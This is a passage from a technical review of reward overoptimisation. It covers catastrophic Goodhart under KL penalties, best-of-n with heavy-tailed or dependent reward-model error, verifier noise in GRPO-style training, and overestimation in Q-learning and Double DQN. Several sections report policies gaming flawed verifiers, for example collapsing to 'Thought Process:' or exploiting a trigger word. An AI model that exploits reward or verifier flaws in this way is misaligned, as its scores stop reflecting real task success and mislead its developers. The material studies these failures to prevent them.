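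For example, suppose the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³, for x above 1. Moving 1 percent of the probability to outcomes above 1,000 raises the mean by about 15 and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Moving 0.01 percent to outcomes above 100,000 raises the mean by about the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.002 nats. With an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ, moving 1 percent above 1,000 would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

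The paper then proves three further results about KL divergence:

- In a light-tailed distribution, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the mean.
- The construction works for language models, because the reward depends only on the finished text and a policy can produce any distribution over texts.
- If true reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. (The printed theorem omits the independence condition, but the surrounding text includes it.)

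If the reward estimate has a heavy tail and true reward has a light one, there are policies whose estimated reward is arbitrarily high and whose divergence from the reference policy is close to zero. Because the divergence is so small, their true reward can barely exceed the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, where "catastrophic" means that optimisation barely improves true reward. The theorem does not imply that the optimised policy is worse than the reference policy.

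The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. With a heavy-tailed estimate, Z in the formula for the optimum is infinite, so the objective has no maximum and the outcome depends on the training process. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the estimate and the divergence would both grow, which might allow true reward to grow too. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence at a fixed limit. They argue that once the estimate is large, such training can raise it further without increasing the divergence, by making rare errors more extreme and sacrificing ordinary quality.

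The argument began in 2023 as online posts that modelled optimisation as keeping only responses whose estimated reward exceeds a threshold. The more technical post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, considers error that is independent of true reward. It proves that raising the threshold eventually returns average true reward to its starting value if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true reward and meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential, and true reward has no upper limit, average true reward grows without limit. A 2024 post extended the argument to KL penalties, and the paper followed.

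The post also shows that selection cannot lower average true reward if the error is independent of true reward. For any given error e, an estimate above t means a true reward above t − e, so selection discards only the responses with lower true reward, which cannot reduce the average.

### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia and the other a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from the chat model Llama 2 with Starling. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama 2's responses looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

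Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also used an optimisation method to search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that gave this response 1 percent of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. If the scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by about five standard deviations.

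These results are consistent with light tails but do not rule out heavy ones. A sample of 16,000 provides little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Both methods also measured the estimated reward rather than its error. Kwa and colleagues regard a light-tailed estimate as strong evidence of light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error would have to be cancelled out by a heavy tail in the true reward.

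Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested what happens when the scores do have heavy tails. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a KL penalty against a small reward model. To make the tails heavy, they raised the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the altered reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model, used in place of true reward, rose and then collapsed. They saw a similar rise and decline with unaltered scores when they trained a policy to exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

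Raising scores to a power in this way preserves their order, so best-of-n would pick the same responses either way. A KL-penalised policy also depends on the size of the scores, and one enormous score can outweigh many ordinary ones. Best-of-n also never makes a response more than n times as likely, whereas in the numerical example above, the policy that was only 0.15 nats away made some outcomes ten million times as likely.

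Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimated reward under best-of-n grows as a power of log n, even with heavy tails. The power is 1/2 for normal tails, 1 for exponential tails and higher for heavier ones. This limits only the estimate, and Gui and colleagues' theorem shows that true reward under best-of-n can still return to its starting value if the scores contain heavy-tailed error.

### The objection that dependence matters more

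One objection is that the results for independent errors address the wrong problem. People worry that an imperfect measure may work in familiar cases and fail in unfamiliar ones, and such errors are not independent of true reward. On this view, finding that reward models have light tails is not very reassuring.

Kwa and colleagues largely accept this. They write that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice, and that the obvious ways of weakening the assumption make the reassuring theorems false. Earlier experiments had found that true reward fell as optimisation continued, which their theorem rules out if errors are independent and light-tailed. They think dependence is the likeliest explanation, because responses with large errors may contain features that people dislike. They also say that better searches might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the reward models in those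 experiments might have had heavier tails than the two they tested. The objection does not affect their result about heavy tails and small KL divergences, because that result does not assume independence.

A counterexample in the paper shows how little the error has to depend on true reward for the result to fail. True reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is therefore light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, and the best responses have no error.

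A response that scores 6 is either six standard deviations above average or an ordinary response with a large error, and the second is about 300,000 times as likely. Average true reward is about 0.7 among responses scoring above 1 but only about 0.3 among those scoring above 4. The paper gives the limit as 0 as this threshold rises. A direct calculation gives 1, the top of the range where the estimate is noisy, but true reward is bounded in either case. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 for every response, true reward would grow without limit, so making the estimate perfectly accurate for the best responses makes optimisation less effective.

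The same thing can happen when wrong answers have more variable scores than right ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers normal scores with a higher mean for right answers and a larger standard deviation for wrong ones. Best-of-n helps at first, because right answers score higher on average. But the highest wrong score grows faster with n than the highest right score, and overtakes it at roughly

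n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Suppose right answers' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The crossover then comes at n ≈ 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it comes at about 3,000. The formula is an approximation for large n, so the figure of 7 is rough. Even so, the comparison suggests that a modest difference in spread, which an overall accuracy score might not reveal, can determine whether a practical value of n is safe.

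Dependence between the error and the true reward can also leave a policy worse than it was at the start. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is normal and its spread depends on true reward, then as n grows, the highest scores in best-of-n sampling eventually come from responses at the level of true reward where the spread is largest. If that level is below average, best-of-n ends up worse than picking a response at random. This happened by n = 512 in one of their simulations. In another simulation where true reward declined, the estimate still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

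Not every kind of dependence makes true reward rise and then fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case in which true reward and error are jointly normal with covariance c. At high thresholds, true reward rises with the estimate by the fraction

(s² + c) / (s² + σ² + 2c),

which is the earlier fraction when c is zero. The fraction is positive if true reward varies more than the error, the case they consider. If the error varies more, it can be negative, but then a higher estimate would have gone with lower true reward from the outset. A jointly normal model therefore cannot produce an initial rise followed by a fall.

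Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example contradicts the idea that heavier tails are always worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had earlier tied the harm from optimisation to long tails in the discrepancy between goal and measure. In the example, the error has a power-law tail, and large errors are more likely when true reward is low. True reward is never negative and averages 1 across all responses. Among responses whose error is more than ten times the smallest possible error, true reward averages 0.01 if one error in 100 is that large, and 0.0001 if only one in 10,000 is. The lighter tail does more damage because, in this example, an error that large is plausible only for a response with almost no true reward.

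### Beyond the region where the estimate is reliable

A reward model may also be accurate for ordinary responses and wrong about the ones that optimisation favours. At a divergence of 8 nats, the new policy's responses are typically about 3,000 times as likely as they were under the reference policy. A developer who checks the reward model on a few hundred responses from the reference policy could easily see none like these.

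*Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward estimates that are wrong in different parts of the reward range. When the estimate was inaccurate for high-reward responses, the policy performed acceptably at a small divergence, but its win rate collapsed as the divergence grew. When the estimate ranked the best 10 percent of responses correctly but was inaccurate for the rest, the policy's performance quickly approached the best achievable. A reward model's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how well it withstands optimisation.

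For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues plot average true reward against the rank of the score, and prove that as n grows, true reward changes direction no more often than this curve does from the lowest rank to the highest. If the curve rises all the way, true reward never falls. If it rises to a single peak and then declines at the highest ranks, true reward also rises and then declines as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, had already identified conditions under which true reward changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. Heavy-tailed errors and dependence both bend the top of the curve downwards, and so would a reward model that misjudges an unusual kind of response.

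Gui and colleagues also looked for such declines in real reward models, using tasks with answers that a program can check. In one test, four reward models chose among up to 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics questions. None showed a statistically supported decline when it saw both the question and the answer. When the researchers removed the question, one model's share of correct choices on the harder set peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256. The decline was no longer significant when they replaced the question with a placeholder. This suggests that the unfamiliar input format, and not just the missing information, caused the decline.

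A broader test used four language models to generate answers for five kinds of task and a range of learned reward models to score them. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. But each prompt had only 32 candidate answers, so the test could not detect a decline that begins at a larger n.

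## Random noise and repeatable error in policy-gradient training

Best-of-n scores each response once and keeps the one with the highest score, along with any error in that score. Reinforcement learning generates and scores new responses after every update, so the effect of an error depends on whether it recurs. *Fresh noise* takes a new value each time a response is scored. For example, a language model acting as a judge may give the same essay a 6 one time and a 7 the next. *Repeatable error* recurs whenever the same response is scored, as when a program always rejects "0.5" because its answer key has "1/2".

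Most recent experiments on this difference use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which an automatic verifier gives each response a 1 or a 0. The verifier might compare the final answer with an answer key or run a program against tests.

### Why fresh noise leaves the expected gradient alone

A policy-gradient algorithm estimates how average reward would change if the policy's weights changed. The standard formula is

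gradient of average r = E[r(y) × ∇ log π(y)],

where E averages over responses y from the current policy, and ∇ log π(y) is the change in weights that most increases the log-probability of y. In practice the algorithm samples some responses, multiplies each one's direction by its score and takes the average.

Training on r + e, where r is the true reward and e is the error, adds the term E[e × ∇ log π(y)] to the expected gradient. If e is fresh noise that averages zero for every response, this term is zero, because the noise makes a response more likely in some updates and less likely in others, and these effects cancel on average. The noise still makes each gradient estimate less precise. If true rewards are +1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the average squared reward rises from 1 to 5, so the algorithm needs about five times as many responses for the same precision.

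If the error is instead a fixed function e(y), the extra term is the gradient of the average of e. Training then maximises the average of r + e, and more samples make the gradient estimate more precise but don't remove the error. An error that is the same for every response has no effect, because ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over responses sampled from π.

A repeatable error does the most harm when the policy can learn where it occurs. Long answers rarely recur word for word, so an error that depended on the exact text and followed no pattern would affect training much like fresh noise. But an error tied to a format or an opening phrase can recur in thousands of different responses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

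### Constant error rates

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a, the false-positive rate, and rejects a right answer with probability b, the false-negative rate. True reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so

average score = a + (1 − a − b) × r.

The expected policy gradient is therefore the true gradient multiplied by 1 − a − b, a quantity known as Youden's index. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the gradient keeps its direction and 70 percent of its length. It vanishes if a + b = 1 and reverses if a + b is greater than 1.

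Gupta and Joshi report verifier error rates measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which makes the factor 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, which makes the factor 0.50.

The score itself is still biased. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a policy that is right 5 percent of the time has an average score of 0.135, which is 0.085 too high. A policy that is right 90 percent of the time has an average score of 0.73, which is 0.17 too low. So even with constant error rates, the score can go from too high to too low as the policy improves.

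With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy depends on the average score divided by β, so verifier noise has the same effect as raising β to β/(1 − a − b). If the reference policy is right 5 percent of the time and β is 0.25, the optimal policy is right 74 percent of the time with a perfect verifier, but only 46 percent with the noisy one.

This helps reconcile two theoretical papers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) argues that noise slows learning without changing the final result as long as 1 − a − b is positive. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports a proof that noise leads to a strictly worse policy. Gupta and Joshi point out that the first result holds without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the equations in *Rate or Fate?* give an endpoint that depends on the noise.

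### Error rates that depend on the response

If the rates a and b vary between responses, training maximises the average of a(y) + [1 − a(y) − b(y)] × r(y), which may have a different maximum from r.

Suppose the verifier always accepts responses that begin with a certain phrase. At first only 1 percent of responses begin that way, and all of them are wrong. Of the rest, 40 percent are right, and the verifier has its usual false-positive rate of 0.1 and false-negative rate of 0.2. Youden's index over all responses is 0.69, slightly below the 0.70 it would be without the phrase. But a response with the phrase always scores 1, while a right answer without it scores 0.8 on average. A policy that maximises the score will therefore use the phrase every time, and its true reward will be zero.

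*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested deliberate flaws of this kind on arithmetic tasks and found that neither the overall error rate nor Youden's index predicted the result well. According to Gupta and Joshi, a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" left the model with 0.6 percent accuracy, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct verifier. When the trigger was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage grew with how often the trigger initially appeared and how much it raised the score.

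The same thing has happened with unintended flaws. In one experiment described in the survey, a language-model judge tended to accept stock openings, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". But not every repeatable error leads to collapse. Another experiment used programming tests that passed some wrong programs. These tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

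### Standardising scores within a group

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and replaces each score with an *advantage*:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Subtracting the mean removes the constant a. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the signal strength depend on q, the share of responses that the verifier accepts. Rad and colleagues show that, in a large group, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by (1 − a − b)/√(q(1 − q)). The table gives this gap for a perfect verifier and for one with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2.

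| Share of answers that are right | Gap, perfect verifier | Gap, noisy verifier | Share of gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 45% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 36% |

The noisy verifier still favours right answers on each prompt. But it weakens the signal more for very hard and very easy prompts than for those in between, so the combined update over many prompts can change direction.

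In small groups, standardisation can also make fresh zero-mean noise change the expected update. In a group of two responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, the advantages without noise are +1 and −1. Independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 reverses their order 24 percent of the time, so the better response's advantage averages only 0.52. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), which instead weights responses exponentially by score, shows that small zero-mean noise changes its expected update by an amount proportional to the noise variance.

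Noise also creates updates where there should be none. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, a perfect verifier gives them equal scores and the policy does not change. A verifier that accepts each wrong response with probability a = 0.1 will accept at least one of the eight 57 percent of the time, and the update then makes a wrong answer more likely. If the errors are independent on each check, these updates cancel out on average, but they add variance.

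### How selection brings the curse back

The gradient argument requires new noise after every update. The winner's curse returns if the algorithm selects on scores it has already drawn.

One common method is to fine-tune the model on the answers that the verifier accepted. Suppose 5 percent of the model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 10 percent of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20 percent of right ones (b = 0.2). Of every 1,000 answers, it accepts 40 of the 50 right ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. About 30 percent of the accepted answers are right, although every one of them has a score of 1. The score is therefore inflated by about 0.70 on average, but a model that reproduced the accepted answers in the same proportions would be about six times as accurate as before.

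The two kinds of error have different effects in a second round of filtering. If the errors are fresh, filtering that model's answers again raises the share of right answers from 30 to 77 percent, because each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by (1 − b)/a, or 8. If the errors are repeatable and the model gives the same answers, the verifier accepts all of them again and the share stays at 30 percent.

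Making many updates on one scored batch turns random noise into repeatable error, because every update uses the same scores. Each update pushes the policy further towards the responses whose scores happened to be too high. GRPO usually limits this by *clipping*, which stops reinforcing a response once its probability has moved too far from what it was when the batch was sampled. In the experiments in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which did not use clipping, random errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

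Developers can also reintroduce the winner's curse by saving the policy at intervals and keeping the checkpoint with the best measured result. With 26 equally good checkpoints, the best result is about two standard errors too high if the measurement errors are independent, and less if the checkpoints share test problems.

### Training with random errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the verifier's decisions. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt.

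| a | b | 1 − a − b | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change at zero matches the theory. The experiment does not show whether noise affects only the speed of learning, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, while the noisy runs were still behind.

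At the same Youden's index of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues relate this to their formulas for the late stage of training, but those formulas predict that learning is faster when there are no false negatives, which is the opposite of the result. The advantage gap explains the result better. When 5 percent of answers are right, the gap is 2.47 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.66 if they are all false positives.

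*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found a less clear difference between the two. In its grid of programming experiments, the peak test reward was 0.892 with both error rates at 5 percent, and 0.895 with a false-negative rate of 40 percent and a false-positive rate of 30 percent. The paper warns that the grid does not establish a general preference between the two kinds of error. Each setting used a single random seed, and each result is the best of up to 26 evaluations, so small differences may be due to chance. With both rates at 50 percent, the verifier's scores carry no information about correctness, but the peak was still 0.781, so other causes, such as what the model could already do, must have contributed.

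Tolerance of reward noise also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed on 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent reversed, although the constant-rate theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

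### Corrections for known error rates

If a and b are known, the average-score equation can be solved for r:

corrected score = (score − a) / (1 − a − b).

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) used an unbiased estimate of this kind. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14, so right answers average 1 and wrong answers average 0. The correction also magnifies random variation, especially when 1 − a − b is small.

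*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a backward correction and adds a forward correction that needs only b. The forward correction gives accepted answers a weight of b and rejected ones a weight of b − 1. The average weight is then zero for right answers and −(1 − a − b) for wrong ones, which preserves the direction of the gradient. Ordinary GRPO would cancel the backward correction, because standardisation removes any constant that multiplies or shifts all the scores. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the policy update.

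The forward correction was also tested with real verifiers. During training, a small language model rechecked a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and b was estimated from how many it judged correct. Across four models, the correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 41.1 to 43.1 percent. Using a language-model judge as the only source of reward gave 29.6 percent.

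In another test, the false-negative rate was 5 percent for some answer formats and 45 percent for others. A hash of the question source, answer key and response determined each error, so errors were repeatable. Uncorrected training reduced the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3 to 17.6 percent, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9 percent. The corrected runs also bypassed GRPO's standardisation, which may account for some of the difference.

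### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong for a question, the verifier rejects every right answer to it and accepts the same wrong answer every time, so such errors do not fit the constant-rate model.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examines an earlier finding that training on answer keys made from a model's own wrong answers was nearly as good as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the earlier dataset and removed 16.4 percent of it, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining 12,769 problems was 8.5 to 10 points less accurate than when trained on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

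The average training reward was 149 percent higher with the wrong keys than with the right ones. The model already tended to give those wrong answers, so it could easily learn to give them more often. The forward correction did not solve the problem when half the keys were wrong, even though Zhu and Kang supplied the true noise rates.

They found similar harm from ordinary human mistakes. Two of the researchers checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals.

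*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reported more favourable results with a similar kind of error, replacing correct keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30 percent replaced, most results stayed close to those with clean data, and Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent replaced. On graph problems, both Qwen and Llama did worse at 50 percent.

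Some of this disagreement is about what counts as robust. Zhu and Kang also found a loss of only 1.5 points with 10 percent of the keys wrong, but they compared each model with one trained on clean data, which is a stricter standard than keeping a gain over the untrained model. The true error rate may also be lower than the stated one if some replacement answers were right, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang rechecked.

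### Random rewards that seem to work

Random rewards contain no information about correctness, so the plain policy gradient is zero in expectation. Yet Shao and colleagues (2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

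Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. A token that already has a probability of 0.9 can become at most 11 percent more likely, so it never reaches a 20 percent limit on increases, while a rarer token can. Clipping may therefore reinforce behaviour that is already likely, including useful behaviour. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to Gupta and Joshi, it finds that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a learning signal and that models outside the Qwen family also gain.

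Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, against 3.8 percent for Llama. On a benchmark free of this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also traces much of the improvement to memorisation. On a different benchmark, it found a small gain on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests the model had learned to format its answers better.

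Memorisation may not explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that when two versions of OLMo-2 were given the same responses and random rewards, one changed more than the other. It argues that random updates can strengthen useful behaviour that the starting model can already produce. Because such gains depend so much on the model and the benchmark, Gupta and Joshi recommend that experiments include random-reward and format-reward baselines, more than one family of models, and test problems published after the model's training data.

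## Overestimated action values in Q-learning and actor-critic methods

An agent that learns action values uses noisy estimates to choose an action at every step. Q-learning also uses the selected estimate to train other estimates, so the winner's curse can spread from one state to another.

### The maximum in the Q-learning update

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation, or *state*, s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the agent takes the action, receives a reward R and arrives in state s′. It then computes

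target = R + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent moves its old estimate part of the way to the target, by a fraction α called the learning rate:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × target.

The agent doesn't know the true values in s′, so it builds the target from its current estimates (*bootstrapping*). By the Jensen argument, the highest of those estimates is too high on average even if each one is unbiased.

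Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated by how much. Suppose that s′ offers n equally good actions, and that their estimates have independent errors, uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. The highest of n uniform draws between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). On the scale from −ε to ε, this becomes 2εn/(n + 1) − ε, or ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). The target multiplies the maximum by γ, so

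average overestimation in one update = γ × ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1).

With five actions, errors of up to 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the expected overestimation is 0.063. It is lower if one action is better than the rest, and zero if the best action's error range doesn't overlap with that of any other action. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more overestimation in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in games, where good moves are usually few.

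### How the bias moves backwards

An overestimated value in one state enters the targets of the states that lead to it, and each of those updates can add its own overestimation. Write c for ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). If every update adds the full amount, the estimate d steps before the goal is too high by

c × (γ + γ² + … + γᵈ).

On a long path this approaches cγ/(1 − γ), which is 19c for a discount factor of 0.95 and 99c for 0.99.

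Overestimation can change which actions the agent chooses because it grows with distance from the goal, while the true values shrink. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the choices would stay the same. Thrun and Schwartz considered tasks in which the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. In these tasks, the estimates must rise along the path to the goal, or a step away from it may look as good as a step towards it. If the full overestimation occurs at every step, the estimates stop rising when γ is above 1/(1 + c). For five actions and errors of up to 0.1, that limit is 0.9375.

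Their second case assumes that the agent has learned every value on a path of L steps correctly except the first. The correct values of the first two steps are γᴸ and γᴸ⁻¹, so the order survives an average update only if

γᴸ⁻¹ − γᴸ ≥ γc.

On a long path the two values are close for any discount factor γ, because both are almost zero when γ is low and they hardly differ when γ is near 1. The gap allows the most error when γ = (L − 2)/(L − 1), which is 0.983 for 60 steps. Even then, with five actions, ε must stay below 0.00943, less than 1 percent of the reward at the goal. With γ = 0.9, the limit falls to about 0.0003.

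These limits assume the worst case for overestimation, in which errors are independent and all actions are equally good. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledged that a neural network's errors generally depend on one another. In their simulation, a robot with five possible moves had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The best of the six learning methods they tried failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98, the highest tested. With one of the less successful methods, estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although no policy could earn more than 1.

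### Choosing with one set of estimates and evaluating with another

In 2010 van Hasselt proposed separating the choice of an action from its evaluation. His *double estimator* splits the data at random into two parts, A and B, and estimates the value of every action from each part. It then picks the action with the highest estimate in A and uses that action's estimate from B as the value of the best action.

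Part A alone determines the choice of k, and the errors in B are independent of A. Whichever option A picks, B's estimate of it is therefore right on average. If r_i is the true value of option i,

E[estimate of k from B] = E[r_k] ≤ max r_i.

The inequality holds because no option is worth more than the best one. So, on average, the double estimator never overestimates the best option's value, and it underestimates that value whenever A might pick a worse option. The estimator is unbiased for the value of the option A picked, but the Q-learning target is supposed to contain the value of the best action.

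The table compares the two methods for two options. Estimates from each part of the data have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, so estimates from all the data have a standard deviation of 0.71.

| Difference in true value | Average error, highest estimate from all data | Average error, double estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.18 |
| 1 | +0.08 | −0.24 |
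| 2 | +0.01 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The double estimator is clearly less biased than the single estimator when the options are equally good. It is more biased when their values differ by 1 or 2, partly because it chooses with only half the data.

*Double Q-learning* applies this idea to the update. The agent keeps two tables of estimates and after each experience picks one at random to update. To update the first table, it finds the best action in s′ according to that table, but puts the second table's value for that action into the target. It swaps the tables' roles when it updates the second. Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to the true optimal values, under conditions similar to those for Q-learning. With unlimited experience and a table entry for every action, Q-learning and Double Q-learning would therefore learn the same values.

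### Roulette and a small grid

Q-learning's estimates can take a very long time to approach the true action values. In van Hasselt's roulette experiment, the agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away for a reward of $0. Each bet loses about 5 cents on average and returns the agent to the same table, where the best choice is to walk away, so the true value of a bet is about −$0.05. After 100,000 trials, each of which updated every action, Q-learning valued all the bets at between $22.63 and $22.67.

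The overestimation begins in the first trial, when at least one bet on a single number probably wins and its estimated value becomes $35. In the second trial, the target for every bet includes 0.95 × $35, or $33.25. The learning rate in this version was 1 divided by the number of updates, which gives every past target equal weight, so the early overestimates fade slowly. A rate that gave recent targets more weight brought the estimates down to about $9.60. In both cases, an agent that took the action with the highest estimated value would never leave the table. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster, without significant underestimation.

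In a second experiment, the agent crossed a small grid, with a random reward of −12 or +10 for each step and +5 at the goal. The reward per step averages −1, so the best policy is to go straight to the goal. Double Q-learning earned much more per step than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the best first action was not much closer than Q-learning's to the true value of 0.36. A method can therefore choose much better actions without estimating their values much more accurately, if its errors change the order of the actions less.

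Some exploration methods deliberately give untried actions high values so that the agent will try them. Van Hasselt distinguishes this from overestimation in Q-learning, which can persist after the agent has tried an action many thousands of times.

### Double DQN

DQN (deep Q-network) is a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates action values from the screen of an Atari video game. To keep its targets stable, DQN computes them with an older copy of the network, refreshed every 10,000 steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) uses this copy as the second estimator. Its method, *Double DQN*, picks the best action in s′ with the current network and takes that action's value from the older copy. The two networks are not independent, and they are identical immediately after each refresh, so the method briefly reverts to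 Q-learning.

Since these games are nearly free of randomness, one might expect little noise and little overestimation. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that randomness is unnecessary. Suppose m actions are equally good, their errors add up to zero, and the average squared error is C. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least

√(C / (m − 1)).

To see why, let M be the highest error, and subtract each error from M. The m differences are non-negative and add up to mM. Their squares add up to mM² + mC, because the errors sum to zero. The sum of the squares of non-negative numbers is at most the square of their sum, so mM² + mC ≤ m²M², which rearranges to the bound. With five actions and an average squared error of 1, the maximum is at least 0.5 too high. The errors don't have to be independent or even random, so the bound also applies to the fixed errors of a network that fits the values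 imperfectly.

In the experiments, DQN overestimated values in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew enormously, and scores dropped as the estimates began to climb. Double DQN used the same settings, which had been tuned for DQN, and raised the median score over the 49 games from 93.5 to 114.7, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100.

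The effect on individual games varied widely. The score on Road Runner rose from 233 to 617, while the score on Centipede fell from 63 to 21. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its results. Because only the target had changed, the experiment is good evidence that overestimation was making the policies worse, but it does not show that removing overestimation helps in every game.

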